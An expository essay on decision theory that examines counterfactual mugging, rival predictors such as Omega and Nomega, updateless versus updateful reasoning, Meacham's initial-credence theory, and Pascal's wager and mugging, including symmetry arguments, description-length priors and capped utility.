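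The comparison also shows how CDT and UDT differ. A falling refrigerator matters to a CDT agent only if the agent thinks one might fall during this experiment, and it can reassure itself by looking at the ceiling. A UDT agent can't remove the influence of a predictor in a different possible world by inspecting its surroundings. The less probable the problem was to begin with, the more easily some contrary possibility can outweigh it, and Omega, a perfect predictor that tosses coins, is extremely improbable from the start.

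In the discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one commenter argues that thought experiments are meant to test particular features of a decision theory. If someone answers the mugging by asking how probable contrary predictors are, the experiment has failed to test the intended feature, and its designer should change it. Even if a reasonable prior turned out to favour Nomega, in the commenter's view, the problem would only need better wording. The commenter adds that this is why such problems describe Omega as completely trustworthy, so that Omega can make the agent believe the set-up and the agent can disregard everything else.

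The person who began the discussion replies that Omega can convince the agent only after they have met, so an agent that acts on this belief has already updated and needs a reason not to update on the coin as well. Another commenter seems content to let the original prior decide in real life. This commenter says that writers normally specify the agent's prior, but that a real agent would use a very broad one and would pay because predictors like Omega are more likely to exist than their opposites.

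These answers support different conclusions. Stipulation is enough to show that UDT pays in Nesov's problem, and that it differs there from CDT and EDT. Showing that an agent ought to pay if it unexpectedly met Omega also requires evidence about the relative probabilities of Omega and Nomega, and a writer's decision to leave Nomega out of the problem is not evidence about them.

### Two proofs

In 2010 another LessWrong contributor tried to turn the stipulation into something the agent could observe. Suppose Omega appears, proves to the agent's satisfaction that Nomega does not exist, and then asks for $100. An agent that ignores how the coin landed but accepts the proof will pay.

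Now suppose Nomega appears instead, with an equally convincing proof that Omega does not exist. Nomega pays according to what the agent would have done in the first situation, after seeing Omega's proof. An agent that would have paid Omega receives nothing. Both proofs can be sound, because each predictor would give its proof in a different possible world. But neither proof protects the agent, because each predictor judges the policy the agent had before it saw any proof.

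The contributor concluded that no agent can modify itself so thoroughly that it never regrets its policy. Someone who intends to pay Omegas will lose if they meet a Nomega, and someone who intends to refuse will lose if they meet an Omega. The best an agent can do is find out which is more common, and the contributor thought that people can only guess. According to the contributor, Nesov had admitted that he did not know what he would do if the mugging really happened to him.

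Nesov replied that Omega would have to prove that Nomega exists in none of the possible worlds the agent gives weight to, or in so few that they make no practical difference. Proving that Nomega is absent from the world in which Omega and the agent are talking is not enough. If Omega could prove the broader claim, the agent could pay without fearing the second situation.

His opponent thought this too strict, because the world in which the coin lands heads also differs from the agent's own, and nobody says that Omega's payment there is impossible. Nesov replied that the two cases are alike. The agent still cares about heads after seeing tails because heads remains one of the possible worlds in its prior. For the same reason, it should keep caring about a Nomega in another possible world, however certain it becomes that none exists in this one.

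Nesov thus defended his problem while granting most of the objection. An ordinary proof that Nomega is absent, even one that would satisfy a scientist or a court, does not change a UDT agent's decision. He held that observations can help such an agent only by showing it which situations its choice affects or by resolving what he calls logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things the agent already accepts. Omega would therefore have to convince the agent that the agent's prior had favoured Omega all along, which Nesov's opponent called "a very tall order".

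This is not quite as hard as it sounds. With the prizes above, Omega only has to bring Nomega's share of the prior below 33 per cent. An agent might never have worked out what its prior implies about such strange creatures, and a good argument could show it. (One proposed argument is that Nomega takes longer to describe than Omega, since a description of Nomega has to mention Omega.) But the agent could in principle have found the same argument before Omega arrived, so the meeting prompts it to do the calculation without adding any evidence that belongs in it.

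An agent could ignore the problem until a predictor appears, and then plan only for the kinds it has seen. One participant in the 2010 discussion proposed this, but admitted that it would leave him open to the first godlike huckster who offered him a decent exclusive deal. He would also get nothing if Nomega appeared first and he was the sort of person who pays.

### Who gains when an agent ignores what it knows

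Perhaps an agent should set aside an observation only when doing so clearly benefits it. Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two classes of problem that this rule would treat differently. In all-upside problems, an agent that chooses from its earlier point of view does better in the situation it is in. In mixed-upside problems, the agent gains in some other possible situation, which it no longer believes is real.

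Demski's all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the predictor's forecast before choosing. If the agent uses the result, it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor cannot fully simulate the agent, but it can still reason that such an agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent instead decides as it would have before doing the calculation, it takes one box. The predictor can foresee that too, so it fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000.

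Another case, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, is closer to the mugging. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way. An agent that refuses because its payment could only make a difference if the coin had landed the other way ends up with nothing in both cases.

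In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, an agent that is asked for money loses $100 by paying, and the benefit comes only if the coin lands heads. Demski calls the claim that paying has the higher expected value "quite subjective", because it depends entirely on the prior. For example, if an agent moves half of its prior from Omega to Nomega, its best policy changes from paying to refusing, even though its actual meeting with Omega is the same.

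The difference between the two classes affects which facts an agent should keep. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, refusing is never the better policy, whatever the odds on the coin, so an agent need not worry about the probabilities its prior gave to heads and tails. But it does need to keep the fact that Omega exists. Suppose it sets that fact aside too, and its prior includes a contrary predictor that pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Refusing is then the better policy if the contrary predictor's share is above about 49.7 per cent. An agent with such a prior would refuse when it met Omega, and get nothing instead of $9,900.

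In that problem, the agent does worse if it ignores Omega's existence, so it has a reason to take that existence as given that does not depend on convenience or on the rules of thought experiments. The agent has no such reason in the mugging. An agent that decides what to take as given by asking how it will fare in its present situation will take both Omega's existence and the result of the coin toss as given, and will refuse to pay.

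One could therefore accept updateless reasoning in all-upside problems and reject it in mixed-upside ones. Demski notes that one can construct decision theories that do this, and thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would do the reverse. A commenter objects that an agent would not keep such a theory for long. Suppose that, before the coin is tossed, the agent is offered the chance to turn itself into one that will pay Omega. By an ordinary expected utility calculation, it should accept. An agent that rejects updateless reasoning in mixed-upside problems therefore has reason to replace its own decision theory, and would soon do so if it could rewrite itself.

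This objection has force against an agent that knows Omega is coming. An agent that thinks Omega and Nomega are equally probable would use the same opportunity to turn itself into one that refuses. Reflective consistency, the requirement that an agent should not want to rewrite itself, ties the agent's later behaviour to its earlier prior but does not determine what that prior should contain.

Demski's doubts are about the coin as much as the predictor. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some very large number is prime. To find the deal attractive, the agent has to reason as though it did not know the answer, but it still has to know enough mathematics to understand the offer. A few quick tests might rule out many candidate numbers without settling whether this one is prime, and it is unclear how many of those tests the agent should apply before choosing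 its policy. Demski finds no obvious line between setting aside too much knowledge and too little.

In an extreme case from the comments, Omega asks for $1 and says that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number had been 4. The second prime number is 3, and an agent that treated the question as open would have to forget nearly all its arithmetic. One suggestion was to adopt whatever ignorance Omega had when it chose the question. But Omega might ask for $10, saying it would have paid $1,000,000 in some world that it thought likely and the agent had always thought absurd. By the agent's own prior, the deal is good only if that world's probability is above about 1 in 100,000. An agent that used Omega's odds instead would accept deals that its earlier self would have wanted it to turn down.

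### Choosing by initial credences

Philosophers arrived at a theory much like UDT by thinking about promises and plans. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* traces the idea to David Gauthier, who advocated choosing whole policies in 1994, and to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. The 2004 paper defended standard decision theory against cases where following it seems to lead to disaster. Meacham developed a version of the idea in his reply to that paper, *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010).

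In one of these cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the second is half of what remains, and so on. He offers them all to Eve, one after another, within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, at a cost of 10. Taking any single piece makes her a little better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes every piece, gains 1, loses 10 and ends up at −9. If she could have bound herself in advance, she might have taken the first hundred pieces and stopped.

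Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself. Meacham calls the idea behind this the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle because showing that Eve would do well if she could bind herself only shows that she would do well in a different situation, and a decision theory ought to help her in the one she is in. This defence might work if every theory led her to disaster, but Meacham offers one that does not.

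His theory tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the start. It ranks comprehensive strategies, which pick an act for every decision problem the agent could face, by their cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here CS is the supposition that the agent follows a particular strategy, and the sum runs over all possible worlds wᵢ. ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence (its degree of belief) in a world under that supposition, and iu(wᵢ) is the utility it initially gave that world. The formula yields an evidential or a causal version of the theory, depending on how one interprets the supposition. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it prescribes for the present problem. No one needs to have made a plan or a promise beforehand. A strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence, so the agent does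 not have to forget what it has learned.

If the formula uses initial credences, an agent following the evidential version pays Omega if it initially considered Omega more than 2.02 times as probable as Nomega, and otherwise refuses. The answer then depends on what "initial" means. Meacham considers taking it literally, as the first credences the agent ever had, but finds this arbitrary. He prefers something like "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. An agent with no evidence has heard of neither Omega nor the coin, so his preferred reading puts the agent in the last row of the table. It doesn't support keeping the knowledge of Omega while setting aside the toss.

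It also makes the answer depend on a dispute about probability. Objective Bayesians hold that there is one correct ur-prior for everybody. If they are right, there is a fact about whether Omega deserves twice the probability of Nomega. Subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different ur-priors. On their view, two agents could follow Meacham's theory correctly, meet the same Omega, and disagree about whether to pay the $100.

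Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should choose by her initial credences when she now has better ones. He replies that if they are objecting that she fails to maximise expected utility by her current credences, they are assuming that standard decision theory is right, which is the point at issue. If they are asking for evidence, he says that we should judge a theory by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct, and that his does well in cases such as Eve's. He admits that it also has odd results. The evidential version prescribes taking only one box in Newcomb's problem even when both boxes are transparent. It also prescribes that an alcoholic go to a bar she enjoys, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even if she believes that she will probably drink once there.

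Intuitions give less guidance about the mugging than about Eve. Meacham's theory can accommodate a firm intuition that the agent should pay, if the initial credence in Omega is high, but it can also accommodate a firm intuition that the agent should refuse. The case therefore tests the theory only after somebody has settled the credences.

A second version of the theory covers an agent that does not know its initial credences. It uses the agent's current utilities and averages over the initial credences the agent now thinks it might have had. Suppose an agent thinks its initial credences were equally likely to have been 80 per cent for Omega and 20 per cent for Nomega, or the other way round. The average is 50 per cent each, so it refuses. If an argument convinced it that the first pair was correct, it would pay, because paying would be worth $3,960 and refusing $2,000. Nesov said Omega would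 need this sort of proof. The proof changes the agent's opinion about its initial credences while leaving those credences fixed. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* argues instead for letting an agent revise its prior.

More recent academic work still depends on choosing an earlier standpoint. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study policies that an agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. For CDT, the best such policy depends on whether that time comes before or after the predictor examines the agent, so they evaluate policies evidentially instead. Their definition of a decision problem includes the probabilities of its starting states, so whoever writes down the problem has already decided whether it includes Nomega.

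Their main proposal extends the simulation argument for one-boxing to other decision problems that involve predictors. They show that, under certain conditions, a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about whether it is being simulated can follow the policy that looked best beforehand.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that hears Omega report tails, if both predictors work by simulation and were equally probable at the start. The agent may be real and facing a real Omega after tails (probability one quarter), it may be Omega's simulation, run after the coin landed heads (one quarter), or it may be Nomega's simulation of a meeting with Omega that never takes place (one half). If the agent cares about what its real counterpart receives, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000, as in the calculation from the prior. Although the agent has updated on everything it has seen, it cannot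 rule out Nomega, because an agent inside Nomega's simulation would also see Omega.

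## Pascal's wager and the claim that opposite predictors cancel out

Nesov's remark that unspecified predictors would almost certainly cancel one another out resembles an old reply to Pascal's wager. In notes left unfinished at his death in 1662, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who cannot tell whether God exists should bet that he does. Critics replied that some other possible god might reward the opposite bet.

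### The wager and its rival gods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the argument as a decision table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ may be any finite numbers.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The argument has three premises: the table gives the right utilities, rationality requires assigning a probability above zero to God's existence, and rationality requires choosing the act with the highest expected utility. If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, which is infinite, while wagering against God has an expected utility of p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. So anyone who accepts the premises should wager for God, however small p is.

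The many-gods objection is that Pascal's table leaves out columns for other possible gods. Diderot wrote in 1746 that "an imam could say as much as Pascal," a line Franklin quotes in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes what Martin called a "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. A defender of Pascal therefore cannot answer the objection just by saying that rival faiths still give people a reason to choose some god or other.

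Suppose the agent gives some positive probability q to a god who grants infinite happiness to everyone who declines Pascal's bet. Declining is then worth q × ∞, which is also infinite. Any positive number times ∞ is ∞, so the two options tie even if Pascal's God is a million times as probable. Ties also arise without a second god. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* describes someone who will wager for God only if one particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. This person's expected utility is infinite too, so Pascal's premises give no reason to prefer wagering outright.

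Schlesinger proposed that when expectations are infinite, people should choose whichever option makes the reward most probable. This rule would break the tie in favour of the likelier god, but the agent would then have to compare p with q. Pascal's argument was attractive because it seemed to work for any probability above zero.

Franklin answers that invented gods should have no weight. He compares choosing a religion to assessing the safety of a nuclear power plant, where a risk committee considers dangers it has some reason to expect and does not hire philosophers to imagine others. In his view, a decision-maker's probabilities are subjective but must rest on evidence, and a god invented to win an argument gets a probability of zero until there is at least a halfway reasonable case for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* criticizes several other replies.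 Some Pascalians appeal to "genuine options" without defining them, and some claim that Pascal could not have known about other cultures, which is untrue.

### What carries over to predictors

Pascal's wager and the problem of Omega and Nomega have the same structure. An unobserved being rewards one disposition, another possible being rewards the opposite one, and the agent must choose its disposition without knowing which being exists.

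Omega's prizes are finite, however, so an agent that compares Omega with Nomega does not face a tie between infinite expected values. It should pay if Omega is more than 2.02 times as probable as Nomega, and refuse otherwise. But a tiny probability can still decide the choice when the stakes are finite. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal's argument only has to persuade a finite number of people, one of whom gives God's existence the smallest positive probability. A large enough finite reward would persuade even that person.

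Unlike Pascal's God, Omega may also appear and provide evidence that it exists. It could show the agent records of thousands of earlier games in which it paid what it promised. An updateful agent would then consider Omega much more probable than before, and would have no corresponding evidence for Nomega. A UDT agent keeps its prior, so the evidence helps it less. It can protect itself from impostors by adopting a policy of paying only predictors with good records. But Nomega could reward agents that would refuse to pay even an Omega with a perfect record.

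If Franklin's rule excludes Nomega because somebody invented it to make a point about UDT, it also excludes Nesov's Omega, which he invented for a thought experiment. If the agent gives both a prior probability of zero, neither contributes to the value of any policy, and a UDT agent that nevertheless met Omega would have no reason either to pay or to refuse.

### A dual for every predictor

In June 2010, a participant in the LessWrong discussion about Omega's and Nomega's proofs argued that contrary predictors cancel exactly. Take any predictor A that does X if it expects the agent to pay Omega and Y if it expects a refusal. Its dual, A*, does Y for agents that would pay and X for agents that would refuse. Suppose the prior gives each of them probability w, and let u(X) and u(Y) be what the two responses are worth to the agent. The pair then contributes:

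Paying: w × u(X) + w × u(Y)

Refusing: w × u(Y) + w × u(X)

The totals are equal, so the pair gives the agent no reason to prefer either policy. (The participant said that the expected payoff from these predictors was zero. Strictly, the difference between the two policies' expected payoffs is zero, but that is enough for the argument.) Each predictor is the dual of its own dual, so all of them can be paired this way.

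Nomega's dual asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to agents that would pay Omega. Another participant called this predictor "Yes-mega". If the prior gives Omega probability a, and gives Nomega and Yes-mega probability b each, the expected values are:

Paying: a × $4,950 + b × $10,000

Refusing: b × $10,000

Paying is better by a × $4,950, however large b is. The earlier calculation favoured refusing because it included Nomega and left out Yes-mega.

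The argument would prove too much if it also cancelled out Omega. In the 2010 version, Omega asks for $5 after tails and pays $100 after heads to agents that would have handed over the $5. Its dual pays the $100 to agents that would have refused but otherwise behaves like Omega, so it lies when it introduces itself as Omega and describes Omega's rules. Omega is honest by stipulation, so the participant considered the lying dual much less probable than Omega. That leaves Omega as the only predictor without an equally probable opposite.

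A critic replied that if honesty affects a predictor's probability, other predictors must also differ in probability from their duals, since some lying predictors will have honest duals. The author answered that the problem guarantees only Omega's honesty. For a version in which all such beings are honest, the author redefined a dual as one that reverses both the original's behaviour and what the original says about that behaviour. Omega's new dual would truthfully announce that it pays people who would refuse its request.

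The critic noticed that this being no longer opposes Omega, because it responds to what the agent would do if the dual asked for money, and an agent can refuse the dual but still pay Omega. The author proposed a third definition to handle the case where Omega refers to itself by name, and the critic doubted that there was a proof. The changes matter because the argument needs a single definition that pairs off every predictor except Omega. If the definition changes with each difficult case, nothing guarantees that the paired predictors are equally probable.

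Omega's exemption also depends on the agent knowing that Omega is honest. A UDT agent would need a reason in its prior to think that honest Omegas are more common than lying ones.

The author had already admitted to feeling uneasy about having no proof that tiny prior probabilities would not dominate once the symmetry broke, especially when the stakes were high. Suppose Yes-mega is as probable as Omega, Nomega is more probable than either, and both Nomega and Yes-mega pay a prize R. If R is $10,000, the agent should refuse only if Nomega is at least 49.5 per cent more probable than Yes-mega, so a rough symmetry is good enough. If R is $10 billion, an excess of one part in two million is enough to make the agent refuse, and nobody can claim to know that two imaginary beings are equally probable to that precision.

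### Counting bits

To go beyond a general impression that opposite predictors are equally likely, an agent needs a rule for assigning probabilities to beings it has never met. One well-known rule, dating back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, favours hypotheses with short descriptions. It gives a hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

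One LessWrong contributor used this rule to defend paying Omega. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe Omega, and the same number to describe a predictor like Nomega that bases its payments on what the agent would do in some other world. A full description of Nomega must also specify that other world. If specifying a world with Omega in it takes another 1,000 bits, a Nomega that bases its payments on that world has a weight of only 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for Omega.

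Perhaps Nomega is by definition a being that interferes with Omega's game, so its description need not pick that world out from all the others. The contributor thought the description would still be longer than Omega's, since it must include Omega and then add the interference. If the addition takes 100 bits, Nomega is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times less probable than Omega. With the usual prizes, even two extra bits would make paying the better policy, because Omega would then be four times as probable as Nomega.

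The contributor's opponent objected that Nomega need not simulate a meeting with Omega, because one can often predict what a program will do without running it. This does not change the count, because a description of Nomega must still specify which behaviour it pays for.

But a description of Omega must specify that behaviour too, since Omega's payment after heads depends on it. It must also include the request for $100, a coin, and rules for collecting and paying out money. Nomega has no coin and collects nothing. It has to know what the request would be, but it can treat the request as a hypothetical message, so no Omega has to exist. It isn't obvious which description is shorter, and the answer may depend on the programming language, since a language with a short built-in command for Nomega would make Nomega's description the shorter one.

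Counting bits is also a problem for the duality argument. If reversing a predictor's rewards takes one extra instruction, the reversed predictor is less probable than the original. A difference of a single bit would make the original twice as probable as the reversed one, so the two would not cancel.

Even if Nomega's description really is 100 bits longer, Nomega outweighs Omega if it offers more than about $6 × 10³³. Large numbers often have short descriptions, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ takes only a few characters to write. Suppose describing a Nomega with a prize of $10¹⁰⁰⁰ takes another 50 bits. The extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but the prize is 10⁹⁹⁶ times as large as the original $10,000. An agent that values money in proportion to its amount will therefore refuse to pay Omega, unless a Yes-mega with an equally large prize cancels this Nomega almost exactly. No fixed penalty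 in bits can prevent this, because somebody can always name a larger prize whose description is only slightly longer.

### A small problem and a rare large one

An improbable predictor can determine what the agent should do even when the prizes are not astronomical. A comment in the discussion of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a post defending FDT, describes two versions of Newcomb's problem. In "Mini Newcomb" the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $1,000. In "Bloody Revenge" the sums are $1 million and $1 billion, but the predictor puts in the billion only if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb.

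Once the agent knows that it is in the large problem, it should take both boxes, since the billion depends on how it would act in the small one. The difficult choice is what to do in Mini Newcomb. Considered alone, one-boxing earns $1,000 and two-boxing earns $1, a difference of $999. But the two-boxing policy also earns $1 billion if the large problem is the real one. If ε is the probability of the large problem and 1 − ε that of the small one, one-boxing is better by:

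(1 − ε) × $999 − ε × $1,000,000,000

| Probability of the large problem | Expected gain from one-boxing in the small problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | $999 |
| 1 in 10 million | $899 |
| 1 in a million | −$1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −$9,001 |
| 1 in 2 | about −$500 million |

The comment gives the two problems equal weight, but a probability of about one in a million is enough to reverse the answer. An agent that ordinarily one-boxes would then take both boxes in Mini Newcomb and nearly always leave with $1. The comment concludes that nobody can say what a decision theory recommends in Mini Newcomb until they specify which problems to consider and how much weight each has.

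The post relies on symmetry to avoid this. It points out that for every "revenge" that pays agents for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, there could be an "apology" that pays them for one-boxing. If the two have equal weight, they cancel out, and one-boxing keeps its ordinary advantage.

The more probable the large problems are, the more nearly equal the weights must be. If the revenge and the apology each have a probability of about 1 per cent, a difference of one part in 10,000 between them is enough to change the answer in Mini Newcomb. If each has a probability of one in a billion, the agent can ignore both, because even a revenge with no matching apology would add only $1 to the value of two-boxing. Symmetry therefore matters least when a rival's probability multiplied by its prize is small, and an agent that could show that this product is small would not need the duality argument.

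One reader of the post asked why an agent should assume that its prior over problems is accurate. The reader saw little point in trying to solve such problems if every answer requires this assumption. An agent could reasonably be unsure whether the probability of Bloody Revenge is nearer to one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, and the right policy differs between the two cases.

### Pascal's mugging

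A very improbable reward can dominate a decision even when no one is making predictions. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99.

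The mugger says that his powers are strictly finite, so Pascal cannot blame the result on the arithmetic of infinity. The result depends on Pascal agreeing to a probability before he hears the offer, because the mugger can then promise enough to make the deal attractive. Baumann (2009) argues in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal's confidence should fall as the promise grows. Pascal reasons this way about money earlier in the dialogue. He gives one chance in 1,000 to getting 100 livres back, but thinks the mugger is much less likely to return 20,000.

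*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes three ways the probability that the mugger will deliver might fall as the promised reward grows. If it falls more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger can always find an offer that Pascal will accept. If it falls at the same rate or faster, a mugger whose small offer fails cannot succeed by making a bigger one. The essay favors the same rate, because otherwise the mugger can change Pascal's answer by splitting one $20 request into 2,000 requests for a penny, each with a correspondingly smaller reward.

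The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the probability to fall. Very few people can be in a position to decide what happens to 20 quadrillion others, so if a mugger threatens that many, Pascal should think it correspondingly unlikely that he is one of those few. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the same reasoning would make people absurdly confident that they cannot affect global warming, which may matter to trillions of people not yet born.

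Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to show that a falling probability may not be enough. Their Pascal thinks the mugger will keep a promise of x days of bliss with probability 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He does not know what the mugger will promise, and guesses that the mugger will offer x days with probability 1/2ˣ. The deal is then worth far less in expectation than his wallet.

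The mugger introduces a boss, who claims that if the offer is x days, another 2ˣ people are silently promising Pascal the same amount. The 2ˣ promises offset the probability of 1/2ˣ, so the expected value becomes the sum of x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) over every possible x. As x increases, the terms approach one millionth instead of zero, so their sum grows without limit. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion that the boss is telling the truth, but dividing by 1,000 quadrillion does not make the sum finite. He can escape by choosing a probability that falls exponentially. The mugger complains that Pascal's only reason for choosing this function is that it lets him keep his wallet, and Pascal more or less admits it.

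Another way out is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a friend who does this with any probability of 1 in 20 or less. He is willing to play a game in which he rolls a 20-sided die, wins a penny on any number from 1 to 19, and loses a fortune on a 20. A lower threshold leads to the same problem with a die that has more sides. Hájek and Jackson also report Kosonen's argument that people who discount small probabilities can be led through a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

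### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan try to show that Pascal can refuse the mugger without giving up ordinary expected utility theory. In their dialogue, a stranger points out that Pascal has considered only the wonderful things that might happen if he accepts the mugger's offer. Somebody else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he declined. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so the two possibilities cancel out and he keeps his money.

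They call a possibility salient if the agent has included it in its calculation. When an improbable reward becomes salient, they allow the agent to disregard it only if a symmetrical possibility, previously overlooked, cancels its expected value. If a series of improbable rewards becomes salient, the agent must be able to match it one to one with an overlooked series on the other side of the choice.

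This does not allow people to ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two chances do not cancel out. Similarly, the mugger may be about to knock Pascal unconscious. The probability that he will do it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, but stepping away lowers it in each of them, so Pascal should step away. The stranger concedes that if the rewards for accepting and declining were not equal overall, Pascal might have to accept the offer.

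The obvious reply is that they are not equal, because the mugger is present and has made a promise. Hiller and Hasan answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability using new evidence. Someone with unlimited magical powers would have little need for a wallet, so the mugger's request for one is evidence against his having them. Omega's demand for $100 is suspect for the same reason, unless the agent has independent reason to trust Omega.

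Hiller and Hasan's proposal shows why the mugger's calculation is one-sided without needing a special rule for small probabilities. It is less convincing as a proof that the two sides are equal. Pascal has no reason to favour either side, but that does not show that they balance to one part in a quadrillion. This objection also troubled the duality argument's author. Hiller and Hasan acknowledge that Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of reply as a solution.

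Matching the possibilities one to one does not help if the totals are infinite. Suppose accepting and declining each lead to an endless list of remote possibilities, all worth one expected day of bliss. If Pascal matches the first item on one list with the first on the other, the second with the second, and so on, everything cancels. If he instead matches the second item on the accepting list with the first on the declining list, the third with the second, and so on, only the first item on the accepting list has no partner, and accepting comes out one day ahead. He therefore needs a reason to prefer one matching to the other.

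The proposal would justify a UDT agent in ignoring Nomega if the agent had overlooked an equally probable Yes-mega. But the agent could also start with Omega and look for a predictor that offsets it. Suppose it finds one that tosses a coin and, after heads, pays $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. If each predictor has probability a, paying is worth a × $4,950 and refusing is worth a × $5,000. The $10,000 rewards cancel, leaving only the expected cost of handing over $100, so the agent refuses for the same reason that Pascal keeps his wallet. An agent that uses symmetry to defend paying must therefore explain why Nomega has an equally probable opposite and Omega does not.

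### Capping utility

The other common remedy is to assume that utility has an upper limit. If no outcome can be worth more than some amount B, a possibility with probability ε can add at most ε × B to the value of a policy. The mugger can then no longer make up for a low probability by promising more. The endless sum in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue also becomes finite, provided the limit applies to the total Pascal could receive from all the muggers.

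Hájek and Jackson explain that the standard axioms of expected utility theory exclude infinite utilities but do not require utilities to have an upper limit. According to the continuity axiom, if someone prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing, some gamble between salvation and nothing must be exactly as good as $1. If salvation is infinitely valuable, no such gamble exists, because any chance of salvation is worth more than $1. Utilities that are always finite but have no upper limit satisfy the axiom, and philosophers disagree about whether to allow them.

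*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers an agent whose utility is capped at 20 billion units and a mugger who asks for 20 units. The mugger would have to persuade the agent that his chance of delivering the full 20 billion was better than one in a billion. The essay also considers an immortal agent that has reached its cap. Nothing it did could improve its life, so it would have no reason to go on eating. A low cap makes an agent stop caring too soon, while a high one leaves it open to muggers whose claims are only moderately implausible. Choosing the cap is even harder for an agent whose goal is to reduce the suffering of a population that may keep growing.

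A cap fits well with the description-length argument, because it stops prizes from growing faster than weights shrink. If the agent values money proportionally up to $20 billion and gives no value to anything beyond that, a Nomega that is 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable than Omega cannot affect its decision, whatever prize it offers. In Mini Newcomb, the agent can ignore rivals if their combined probability is below about one in 20 million. But Bloody Revenge pays only $1 billion, which is under the cap, so a probability of one in a million still reverses the answer. Nomega's original $10,000 is also far below any sensible cap, so the agent still has to decide whether Omega is more than about twice as probable as Nomega.

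## Broad priors that prevent learning

An updateful agent that cannot tell whether Omega is more probable than Nomega can learn from experience. It starts with a broad prior, which gives some probability to every predictor anybody could describe, and uses its observations to learn which ones are real. The prior has to be broad because no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. A UDT agent can start with the same prior, but it still evaluates its policies by that prior after a lifetime of observations.

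### Lizard world

Demski argues in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that the usual conclusions about UDT are less secure than they look. People who say that a UDT agent pays Omega take the agent's prior straight from the description of the problem. A more realistic agent would have existed for some time before meeting Omega, and would need to work out that it was in Nesov's game rather than one of many other situations. It will pay only if nothing else in its prior gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

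His example is an agent whose prior gives equal probabilities to ending up on Earth and ending up in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and richly reward any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. (They make an exception for their own offer, since adopting a policy to please lizards one may never meet is itself updateless.)

Suppose the agent would play Nesov's game on Earth, and that the lizards' reward is R. By the prior:

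Paying Omega: 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475

Refusing: 0.5 × R

If R is more than $4,950, the UDT agent's policy is to refuse. After ten years on Earth without seeing a lizard, an updateful agent would give Lizard World a probability close to zero. The UDT agent has the same evidence but still includes 0.5 × R in its calculation, because the lizards reward whole policies, including what the agent does on Earth after ten years without lizards. So it still refuses Omega, even though it will never receive the lizards' reward on Earth.

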